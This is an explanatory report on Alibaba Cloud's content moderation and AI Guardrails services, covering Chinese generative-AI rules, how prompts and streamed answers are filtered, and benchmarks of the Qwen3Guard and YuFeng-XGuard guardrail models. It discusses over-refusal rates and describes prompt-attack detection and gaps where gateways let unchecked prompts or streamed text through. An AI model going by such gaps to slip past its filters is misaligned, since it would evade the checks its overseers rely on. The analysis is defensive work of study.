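# Alibaba's content security services and their use on AI-generated content

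## Where the service came from and the rules it must meet

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, sells software that checks text, images, audio, video and documents for material that is illegal or unwanted in China. Websites and apps have used it since 2015 to screen what their users post. Companies now also use it with generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, to check both what people ask and what the models produce.

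*千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, Alibaba's public notice on the algorithm behind its Qwen chatbot, describes how the app filters both questions and answers. Each message a user sends first goes through a safety filter. If it fails, it never reaches the model, and the user gets a stock reply. If it passes, the model writes an answer, which is also filtered before the user can read it. Alibaba does not name the product that does this filtering, so Qwen may or may not run on the service that Alibaba Cloud sells, but customers of that service can buy the same two checks. Alibaba warns in the notice that false or biased output may remain after automatic filtering and human review, and that people may draw out more of it with malicious prompts.

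### From scanning websites to guarding chatbots

The service began as a website scanner, which Alibaba Cloud's release history dates to 12 May 2015. That October it added scanning of files that customers keep in Alibaba Cloud's online storage, and in December it added an API, which lets customers' own software submit content and receive results. In August 2017 the API began detecting "sensitive faces", terrorism, political content and advertisements in images, pornography in video, and spam in text. Audio detection followed in 2018. From January 2021 customers could also hire human reviewers around the clock, either to do all the reviewing or to check a selection of the software's results.

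Alibaba Cloud's *What is AI Guardrails?* traces the product to the company's experience policing its own large platforms: Alibaba Cloud, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay. This account comes from the seller's product page, but it is plausible.

The service's name has changed more than the service itself. An older name is Green Net, and "green" still appears in the service's web addresses. Alibaba was using that name on 13 July 2021, when it announced a laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development (AAIG). According to AAStocks' *阿里(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a Hong Kong market news report, the lab had more than 100 algorithm engineers, and Green Net was its product for recognising risky content, with more than 200 uses inside and outside the group and over 10,000 business customers. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence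 Governance Laboratory* gives the number of researchers as 120 and applies the figure of 200 to the AI applications the lab was working on, not to uses of Green Net. All these figures are Alibaba's own, as relayed by news outlets. The service had already been on sale for six years, so the announcement tied an existing product to a new lab.

According to Alibaba Cloud's *AI Guardrails product overview*, AI Guardrails is now the name of a family of two products. It is also the usual name for one of them, which protects AI applications. Besides banned content, that product looks for threats specific to language models, such as prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions). Customers can use it with other companies' models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The other product, Content Moderation, is for what users post on social networks, shops, games and video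 sites. Its prices start at 7.5 yuan per 10,000 pieces of text and 15 yuan per 10,000 images for each type of use. Where the two overlap, Alibaba Cloud tells customers to choose based on the main activity. For example, a social app whose users upload AI-made pictures needs Content Moderation, while a companion chatbot needs AI Guardrails.

*阿里给出了AI治理路径* (Liu, 2024) reports a seminar talk in which Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice president, distinguished two kinds of safety measures. The first kind is built into a model through screened data, safety examples in training and tests before launch. The second kind, which includes AI Guardrails, forms an "external fence" around the model once it is in use.

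### What the rules demand

Chinese regulation largely determines what the software looks for. The main regulation for generative AI is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies or universities that develop or use generative models without offering them to that public.

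Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a broad phrase, to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), treats these two duties as the core of the regime. It also describes an early sign that companies took the change seriously. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, on the ground that they lacked the licences to operate in China.

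The Measures remain interim in name, and the CAC still cited them as the basis for filing in November 2026. A general AI law was still in preparation in July 2026, when the national planning agency called for faster work on it, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Separate measures on AI services that interact in a human-like way took effect that month. The CAC also reported that in the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications, officials had acted against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million items of illegal information.

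The detailed numbers are in a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed it, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a provider who wants approval has good reason to meet it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets the minimum number of keywords and test questions a provider should collect for each risk.

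| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
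| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of a likeness | No minimum | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 entries in total. The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500, so the provider chooses which risks most of the entries cover. The question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and cover every language and type of output the service offers. The provider must update the library at least weekly and the question bank at least monthly.

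Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions that the model must refuse, and the other contains questions that it must not refuse about China's system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. Under the standard, the model must refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and must answer everything else.

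To test a model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and judge the answers by hand, then do the same with software. In both tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. To test refusals, assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 90 percent minimum is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal percentages and the sizes of the banks are in an annex of reference methods.

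The 90 percent figure applies to "model-generated content", meaning what the model puts out directly, before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot reach it by adding a strict filter to a model that falls short. The standard also requires providers to check what users type in, using keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) or other means. They must warn users that repeated illegal input will lead to measures such as suspension, and employ enough staff to monitor the service. They must also filter all training data and reject any source where more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. Separate rules require labels on generated images and videos.

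Alibaba Cloud and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, helped draft the standard, along with Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba therefore sells filters to customers who have to meet rules it helped write. CSET considers it unclear whether the more stringent measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

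### How filing works

Filing means submitting an algorithm or a service to the regulator with supporting documents. China has two filing procedures and a lighter procedure called registration, and a single product may have to go through all three.

Algorithm filing is the oldest requirement. It is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions cover more than their name suggests. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists five types of algorithm, including personalised feeds, content generation, and search and filtering. In January 2023, separate provisions on "deep synthesis", the regulatory term for technology that generates or alters media, extended the requirement to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

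A provider whose service could sway or mobilise the public must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes the steps. The company first files its own details in the CAC's online system and waits for approval. It then enters details of the algorithm and the product that uses it. It also submits a signed commitment, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report, and a public explanation of how the algorithm works and what it is for. Once the filing is complete, the company displays its filing number on its website or app.

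Filing a generative AI service is more demanding, because officials test the product. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, assesses its own service and submits the results. The submission includes a safety assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules for annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one with it off, so officials can see how the model behaves on its own. This fits the standard's emphasis on unprocessed output.

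The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time and makes the final decision. A company that fails the national review has to submit a new application.

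Registration is for applications that call someone else's filed model, usually through an API. Local CAC offices handle it. The company does not have to submit a safety assessment report, but the Guangzhou guide still requires blocked keywords, test questions and a description of how the company reviews content. A small developer therefore has an obvious reason to rent a filter instead of building one.

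The number of such developers is growing. By 31 October 2026 China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to regulator figures reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). An application already online must show, in a prominent place or on its product page, which model it uses and the filing or registration number.

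### What Alibaba has filed

Alibaba says Qwen has gone through all three procedures. Its notice lists a filed algorithm from DAMO Academy, the group's research institute, and two filed models. DAMO Academy's Hangzhou company filed the language model, Tongyi Qianwen, and another company, 上海魔搭科技有限公司, filed Tongyi Wanxiang. A third company registered the app on 12 May 2025 as Tongyi, number Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081.

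Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) fits with this. It reports that Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen to the public in September 2023, after the authorities had approved its registration, but that too comes from a company statement. The outside evidence for the algorithm is better. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the CAC's published records up to April 2025, lists a multi-purpose model from DAMO Academy, number 330110507206401230035, which appears to be the same one. The analysis counts 66 entries for Alibaba and Ant, more than for any other Chinese technology group, compared with 52 for Tencent and three for DeepSeek. Trivium China notes that such totals mostly reflect how many subsidiaries and apps a group has.

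The filter on Alibaba Drive, the group's online file storage service, is itself filed as a "content security algorithm", number 330110833196405230011. Alibaba's public explanation of it, *阿里云盘算法服务说明*, describes four stages: intake, recognition, review and disposal. The system takes in the text, images, videos and other material on the drive. Several kinds of model, including deep learning models, then check it for risks and sort what they find by level of confidence. Each level is handled differently, and the process ends with a decision on what to do about the offending material.

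The targets include pornography, gambling, terrorism, fraud, defamation and "feudal superstition". The algorithm applies when people upload, store or share files, so it appears to reach files that a user never shows to anyone. In the notice, Alibaba doesn't publish error rates or the confidence levels at which it acts against a file. It also doesn't say whether a person is involved in the review stage.

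## How a prompt and an answer are checked

*Content moderation*, a guide to Alibaba Cloud's LangStudio tool for building AI applications, includes a log of what happens when someone asks a chatbot for a plan to rob a bank. The application first sends the question to the moderation service. The service returns the label `contraband_act` (suspected prohibited activity), a confidence score of 100, the words that triggered the label ("rob a bank") and a risk level of "high". It also returns an apology for the application to show, saying that an AI cannot help with illegal activities. LangStudio then rejects the request without running the model. When someone types "Tell me about Alibaba Cloud", the service returns a risk level of "none" and the question goes on to the model.

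If the model runs, its answer is checked separately. Alibaba Cloud's *Content moderation best practices for AI scenarios* lists the service to call for each check in four kinds of application.

| Application | Check before the model | Check after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | `llm_query_moderation` | `llm_response_moderation` |
| Text to image | `llm_query_moderation` | `aigcCheck` |
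| Image to image | `baselineCheck` | `aigcCheck` |
| Image understanding | `baselineCheck` | `llm_response_moderation` |

The type of input determines the first check, and the type of output determines the second. People who upload a picture usually type an instruction with it, but the guide lists no check for that text, so a developer who accepts both would presumably have to add one.

These services still work, but AI Guardrails also has a newer interface, called MultiModalGuard.

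### One call for several risks

Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal real-time moderation API integration guide* describes the newer API call. The customer's software specifies a service, such as `query_security_check_pro` for prompts or `response_security_check_pro` for answers, and attaches the material to be checked. The limits are 2,000 characters of text, one image of up to 20 MB and one file of up to 10 MB. Some services accept text together with an image or a file.

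The call can cover banned content, prompt attacks, personal or business data, invented facts, malicious links, malicious files and checks that customers define themselves. For generated images, it can also return a watermarked copy. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview*, only the check for banned content, which includes pornography and political content, is on when a customer activates AI Guardrails. Customers have to switch on the checks for sensitive data and for prompt attacks, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They pay for each of these two checks separately.

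For each finding, the service usually returns a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score measures confidence that the label applies, not how harmful the content is. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain how it calculates the score, so a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean the label is right 80 percent of the time.

Thresholds turn the score into a risk level of high, medium, low or none. Customers can adjust the thresholds in one-point steps. Alibaba Cloud recommends acting on high-risk content directly, sending medium-risk content to a human reviewer, and ignoring low-risk content unless the customer needs to catch as much as possible. Sensitive data has a separate scale, from S0 (nothing sensitive) to S3.

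Each check also suggests one of four actions, from most to least severe: block the content, mask part of it, watch it (let it through but record it) or pass it. The service's overall suggestion is the most severe one that any check produces. Only the sensitive-data check can suggest "mask" or "watch". According to Alibaba Cloud's *Configure check items*, the customer can choose between masking, blocking and watching for each type of data. No suggestion corresponds to the advice about human review, so a customer who wants a person to look at medium-risk content has to use the risk level instead of the overall suggestion.

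The guide includes a sample response to a prompt that triggers six checks at once. Alibaba Cloud evidently made up the sample response to show every field, but it also shows how the rule works.

| Check | Finding | Level | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious links | Link that steals information | High | Block |
| Sensitive data | Mobile phone number | S2 | Mask |
| Prompt attacks | Attempt to stop the model from refusing | High | Block |
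| Customer's own check | Phrase the customer treats as a business risk | High | Block |
| Banned content | `political_entity`, and a match with the customer's word list | High | Block |
| Invented facts | Claim the reference text does not support | Medium | Block |

The overall suggestion is "block". The response also contains an edited text with "[Mobile phone number]" in place of the number, but an application that follows the suggestion would not use it. If the phone number had been the only finding, the suggestion would have been "mask", and the application could have passed on the edited text.

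The check for invented facts, which is in public preview, compares the answer with a reference text supplied by the customer and looks for claims that the reference does not support. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, the reference describes a thermos cup's material, capacity and heat retention. The model's text adds the claim that the cup is water-resistant, and the service recommends blocking the text, with a confidence of 95. If the customer forgets to send a reference, the check doesn't run, and the service reports no error and returns the same response as it would for an accurate answer.

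### Political labels, word lists and prepared replies

Alibaba Cloud's *Content Moderation Plus for LLMs* lists 34 labels for built-in risks. Six are political: political figures, political entities, sensitive political content, banned political figures, prompts meant to produce political content, and "enhanced protection for political content", which the guide doesn't explain. Five more cover religions, one each for Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism.

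Many of these labels describe a subject, not an offence. The guide defines `political_entity` only as "suspected political entities", without listing the entities or explaining what about them is a problem. A developer who blocks everything with a political label may refuse ordinary questions about China's system that the national standard requires models to answer. Customers can switch individual labels off, and the change takes two to five minutes. For users of Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for running AI models, Alibaba Cloud keeps some "red-line" labels permanently on but does not say which.

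Customers can also add their own word lists. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Library management*, a word on a customer's blacklist triggers a "customized" label, which counts as high risk by default. The software ignores whitelisted words and checks the rest of the text. An account can hold up to 20 word lists with 100,000 entries in total. Entries can combine words, so that "WeChat&part-time" matches only text containing both, a pattern typical of job scams. Otherwise, the software matches entries exactly, ignoring capitalization.

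Alibaba Cloud does not let customers view or export its built-in word lists. Customers therefore cannot submit those lists in a regulatory filing and still need a keyword list of their own.

When a check finds a risk, the application can show a prepared reply in place of the model's answer. Customers can write up to 10,000 replies and link up to three libraries of them to each label. The service picks a reply at random from the customer's library, or from Alibaba Cloud's if the customer has none that fits. If a prompt matches a question in a knowledge base, the service returns the standard answer stored there instead of a refusal, so a user who asks about a delicate subject may get a prewritten answer.

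### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it. If a developer checked only the full answer, the user would already have read it, and the text might be too long for one check. In Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, the application therefore sends each fragment as it arrives, with a session identifier. The service joins fragments that have the same identifier and checks each new one together with the text before it.

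The guide gives two limits for the joined text of a chatbot's answer: 5,000 characters in its description of the feature and 2,000 in its technical specification. The larger limit is probably right, because Alibaba Cloud says in its main guide to the same service that joined text can be as long as a single request. A request can contain up to 5,000 characters for an answer and 2,000 for a prompt.

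Frequent checks are expensive. Alibaba Cloud gives the example of an application that calls Qwen-turbo, one of its language models, ten times a second. Answers average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or 864 million tokens a day in total. Checking every 200 tokens requires 4.32 million checks a day. At 7.5 yuan per 10,000, the checks cost about 97,200 yuan a month, compared with about 207,000 yuan for the model itself.

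But the same guide lists `llm_response_moderation`, the service meant for chatbot answers, at 15 yuan per 10,000. At that price, the checks cost about 194,400 yuan a month, nearly as much as the model. Checking every 500 tokens would reduce the cost to about 77,800 yuan, but users could see more unchecked text.

The guide recommends renting fixed capacity instead, at 3,333 yuan a month for every 100 checks a second. The application in its example produces 10,000 tokens a second. Renting 1,000 checks a second, for about 33,300 yuan a month, would therefore allow one check every ten tokens, not every three to five as the guide says. Checking every five tokens would need twice the capacity and cost about 66,700 yuan a month, which is still much cheaper than paying per call for a check every 200 tokens.

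All these prices come from the guide, which is undated, so they are better for comparing options than for budgeting. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of billing for dedicated instances*, also undated, lists the same price of 15 yuan per 10,000 calls for the newer prompt and answer checks, plus a monthly fee for reserved hardware.

For the newer interface, Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to divide a stream. The application can send a fixed batch each time a set number of characters has built up, or a sliding window that repeats some of the earlier text to give the software context for the new words. A faster service, `response_security_check_hp`, is for customers who want each check to take less than 100 milliseconds, but it suits only fixed batches.

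In this design, the application shows each piece of text only after it passes. If a piece fails, the application stops the model and removes or replaces any harmful text already on screen, though the user may have read it by then.

Developers check generated text at very different intervals. The question-answering service in Alibaba Cloud's *Integrate security review for Q&A* checks its output every 10 characters. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, sends text for checking about every 300 characters, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Integrate with the Dify platform*.

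### Ways to connect

A developer can call the service directly, switch it on in Model Studio, or connect to it through a gateway, which is software that passes traffic between applications and models. Calling it directly gives the developer the most control, since their own code handles each result.

Model Studio requires the least work from the developer, who adds a header, `X-DashScope-DataInspection`, to each request and sets its input and output fields to `cip`. Alibaba Cloud then picks a moderation service based on the model. The Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max series get a "pro" version, which sometimes uses a language model as a judge, and other models get a simpler one. Alibaba Cloud recommends the versions based on Qwen3Guard, its own guardrail model. It charges by the token, with a minimum of 1,000 tokens per check.

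If a prompt or answer fails a check, the developer gets a `data_inspection_failed` error instead of an answer. Alibaba Cloud's example is again a request for a plan to rob a bank, but here the error message is "Output data may contain inappropriate content." Taken literally, this means the question passed the first check and the answer failed the second. In LangStudio, which uses a different moderation service, a nearly identical question failed the first check.

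Gateways suit companies that use several models, but their settings leave more room for mistakes. Alibaba's own gateway has separate policies for checking and blocking, as Alibaba Cloud's *Enable Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains. A blocking policy does nothing without a checking policy, even if the product is turned on. A rule to block prompt attacks also has no effect if the checking policy doesn't cover them. The default protection level is "Low", which blocks only high-risk content. Once the customer turns on checks of the model's answers, the gateway stops streaming them, so users wait longer but don't see unchecked text.

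Alibaba Cloud's *AI content moderation* describes a separate plug-in in which the checks on prompts and answers are both off by default. When a check refuses a prompt or answer, the plug-in returns its recommended reply with status code 200, the usual code for success, so the refusal looks like any other answer to the software that receives it.

Other companies' gateways can use the service too. Apache APISIX's *ai-aliyun-content-moderation* documents a plug-in for APISIX, an open-source gateway. By default, the plug-in checks prompts but not answers. If the customer enters the wrong secret key, the check fails, and the gateway may send the prompt to the model anyway and only log an error. If the customer turns on answer checks but keeps the default mode, the verdict on a streamed answer arrives at the end, too late to withdraw the text.

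The filter can be blunt. In one example from the documentation, the gateway uses the standard threshold and rejects "Stupid, what is 1+1?" because the service rates the insult as high risk.

AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, does the opposite and blocks the request by default if Alibaba's service fails or takes too long, according to API7's *Alibaba Cloud AI Guardrails*. This default is safer for a provider with a legal duty to filter, but it means an outage at Alibaba Cloud would also take the chatbot down. AISIX splits long texts into pieces of up to 2,000 characters and checks them one after another, so both the delay and the bill grow with the length of the text. If the service suggests masking something in the middle of a stream, AISIX normally blocks the content, because it cannot edit words it has already sent.

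### Delays, errors and missing context

Alibaba Cloud says an ordinary check generally takes seconds, and one that runs in the background takes about 30 seconds. A delay of seconds on both the prompt and the answer would be noticeable in a chat, which helps explain why the company also sells a faster service. It says that image checks can produce false alarms and misses, and that it cannot guarantee complete accuracy. Text checks can also go wrong, for example when the software splits a sentence into words incorrectly. Customers can adjust their thresholds and word lists, or report errors to Alibaba Cloud.

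By default, MultiModalGuard checks each request separately, so it may miss a risk that becomes clear only across several messages. Alibaba Cloud advertises AI Guardrails as using conversation history to detect manipulation over several turns. This is compatible with the default because customers can apply to have context moderation switched on. The older text service also uses earlier requests from the same account if the customer supplies an account identifier.

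Alibaba Cloud also limits the volume of calls. According to its *Billing for scale-out packages*, the default limit is 50 calls a second, or 10 when files are involved, and an extra 100 calls a second costs 333.30 US dollars for a week. Dedicated hardware costs at least 50,000 yuan a month. The models on that hardware do not receive the updates Alibaba Cloud makes to the shared version, which is a drawback for a filter that has to keep up with the news.

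Alibaba Cloud also sells separate services for use outside mainland China. Some are "global editions" within MultiModalGuard, with names ending in `_cb`. Others run from Singapore and have names ending in `_intl`. Alibaba Cloud's *API integration guide*, updated in January 2026, covers the Singapore services. On the international price list, last updated on 31 March 2026, checks for banned content, prompt attacks and sensitive data each cost 6 dollars per 10,000 calls, or 18 dollars for all three.

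The international guide doesn't explain how the rules differ from those in China. Its sample response contains the labels `political_entity` and `political_figure`, but the sample request names the mainland service, so Alibaba Cloud may have copied the example from the Chinese guide.

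## The models that make the judgment, and AAIG's part in them

Alibaba Cloud says little about the models it uses to screen text. Its *Benefits* page, which advertises AI Guardrails, describes an "intelligent dual-engine". One engine is Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model that Alibaba has published, and the other is a moderation model that the company fine-tuned (trained further for one task) from its Qwen language models. Together they are meant to catch disguised wording, such as homophones and metaphors. An earlier version of the page, *Content Moderation:Benefits*, made the same claim on 25 September 2025. The company doesn't name the second model or give test results for it there. It also doesn't say which version of Qwen3Guard the product runs, or what happens when the two engines disagree.

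### Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team, which makes Alibaba's language models, built Qwen3Guard. AAIG had no visible part in it, since nobody credited in the technical report is also credited with AAIG's own guardrail. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), all free to download. The team trained them on 1.19 million examples, about 27 percent in Chinese and 22 percent in English.

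The model reads a conversation and a list of categories, then writes a verdict of "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" and names the category. The nine categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. By definition, the political category covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. But the instruction sent to the model with each text contains the category's name without this definition, so what the model flags in practice depends on its training examples.

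The "controversial" label is for text that some operators would block and others would allow. To find examples, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe text, so that one model in each pair was stricter, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator using strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, while one using loose mode allows it.

On English prompts, Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard, an open multilingual rival, depends on using the better of its two modes for each test set. Guardrail papers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flagged) into one number, here out of 100. Scored with the better mode on each of seven sets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 90.0, against 87.0 for PolyGuard. But an operator has to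 choose a mode in advance, and the model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard.

Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese depends heavily on its results on politically sensitive material. For this category, Zhao and colleagues used an in-house set of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. On the prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 88.6 in strict mode, and the best rival, PolyGuard, scores 48.3. Across all three Chinese prompt sets, Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 16.7 points, but without the political set the lead shrinks to 4.9. The rivals' developers had probably never tried to enforce this policy, so the test mostly confirms that Qwen3Guard was trained on it and the others were not. That training is still useful for a service that has to satisfy Chinese regulators.

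A separate version, Stream Qwen3Guard, judges an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it. To train it, the team had to find where the harm began in each harmful answer. They cut answers off at successive points and had several language models continue from there. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model judged the text so far to be already unsafe, they marked that point as the start of the harm. In use, the model has to flag two tokens in a row before the answer counts as unsafe, so a single odd word doesn't stop the answer.

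This version scores about two points lower on average than the one that reads whole answers. In nearly 86 percent of cases in a test on 813 answers, its first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. It does not reread the earlier text at every check, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

Qwen3Guard can also help make a chatbot safer before any filter is added, which matters because the national standard tests a model's unfiltered output. The team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward in training a small Qwen3 model. When the reward counted only safety, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers, as judged by an outside guardrail, rose from 64.7 to 98.1 percent, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent. These figures are for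 the model answering without written reasoning.

### How YuFeng-XGuard works

AAIG's main published guardrail is YuFeng-XGuard, which Lin, Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026 (*YuFeng-XGuard*). It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3. The smaller model was trained to imitate the larger one.

XGuard takes its categories from S-Eval, a public set of safety tests for language models. XGuard has 28 categories in nine groups: crime, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, inappropriate advice, and risks involving minors. Five of XGuard's nine core contributors also co-wrote S-Eval.

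The lab gathered training material from many public safety datasets, with S-Eval as "a key foundation". Where a dataset had only questions, several language models, including some with their safety training removed, generated the answers. A large model then labelled each example and explained the label, and a more capable model checked its output. This produced 2.8 million training samples, but there are fewer distinct texts because the lab put each one into several differently worded instructions.

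When XGuard judges a text, the first token it produces is a short code for a category, such as `dw` for dangerous weapons or `sec` for safe. The probability of that token is the confidence score. If the operator wants an explanation, the model goes on to write one. Otherwise it stops after the first token, which keeps the check fast.

The operator sets a threshold τ_c for each category c. If XGuard picks category c with confidence s_c, the text counts as unsafe when s_c ≥ τ_c. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping site bans hunting tools, and someone asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. XGuard picks the banned-goods category with a confidence of 0.67. Lin and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers in their tests, so this prompt would be blocked, but an answer with the same score would pass.

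The rule can miss unsafe text because only the top category counts. Suppose XGuard assigns probabilities of 0.40 to hacking, 0.35 to malicious code and 0.25 to safe. The unsafe categories total 0.75, but the text passes at a threshold of 0.5 because the top score is only 0.40. To catch such cases, an operator would need lower thresholds or a rule that adds the unsafe scores together.

XGuard gives its verdict before it starts to explain, so the explanations probably don't expose its reasoning, although Lin and colleagues present them that way. They also tried putting the explanation first, on a version trained with less data, and accuracy usually fell. On responses, the average F1 dropped from 80.6 to 78.3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct verdicts, largely fixed this, but they left it out of the final model because it did little for fast checks. A human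 reviewer may still find the explanations useful as a summary of what might be wrong with a text.

### Changing the rules without retraining

Operators can change what the larger XGuard model looks for by adding rules in ordinary language to its instructions. A new category needs a one-letter code, a name and a description. Operators can also widen or narrow the built-in categories. In one example, a platform limits the terrorism category to explicit praise for leaders of groups that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognises as terrorist. XGuard then passes a sympathetic remark about an armed group, because the remark doesn't praise any such leader.

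To teach this skill, the lab had another model generate rules for existing examples. Some rules kept the original verdict and others reversed it, so XGuard had to follow the rule instead of its existing criteria for harm.

The method works well for new categories. On the lab's own test of added shopping rules, XGuard has an F1 of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, with precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.84. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a larger guardrail that also accepts written policies, has an F1 of 0.77. The ordinary Qwen3-8B model scores about the same as XGuard, 0.92, if it reasons at length first, which takes more computing.

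Changing an existing category is harder. XGuard's F1 on that test is 0.75 and its precision is 0.65, so about one in three texts it flags is acceptable under the revised rule. The other models do no better on precision, and the best F1 among them is 0.77. An operator who narrows a category to reduce false alarms should test the new rule before relying on it.

### Does XGuard lead?

Across the paper's standard tests, XGuard-8B has the highest average F1, at 82.8 on prompts and 85.7 on responses. The best competing models are PolyGuard on prompts, at 79.4, and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode on responses, at 83.6. But both averages include S-Eval, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how they kept its test questions out of the training data. Even if they kept them out, XGuard, unlike the competing models, was trained on S-Eval's own definitions of harm.

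Recomputing the averages from the published scores changes the ranking:

| Average F1 | XGuard-8B | PolyGuard-7B | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all ten tests | 82.8 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Prompts, without S-Eval | 81.7 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Prompts, without S-Eval and the over-refusal test | 86.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| Responses, all seven tests | 85.7 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
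| Responses, without S-Eval | 84.9 | 74.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

When S-Eval is excluded, Qwen3Guard's loose mode overtakes XGuard on responses. XGuard still leads on prompts, but only because of the over-refusal test, which contains many harmless questions that look dangerous. XGuard scores 41.9 on that test, against 10.3 for PolyGuard and 10.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode.

That result deserves credit because a guardrail that blocks harmless questions makes a chatbot less useful, and China's standard limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores fairly close, at 36.7, but misses far more harmful prompts on several other tests. XGuard combines good detection with fewer false alarms, although its score of 41.9 is still low.

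The paper's evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. XGuard-8B averages 97.6 on attack prompts, against 94.2 for PolyGuard, but one of the three tests comes from S-Eval and another from an Alibaba security contest. Most models score above 98 on the third, so it does little to distinguish them.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from outside Alibaba, compared 18 guardrails in English and Chinese. The researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, also checked the reasoning that some models write before they answer. That reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal.

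| F1 on TRACE | XGuard-8B | PolyGuard-8B | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 88.3 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
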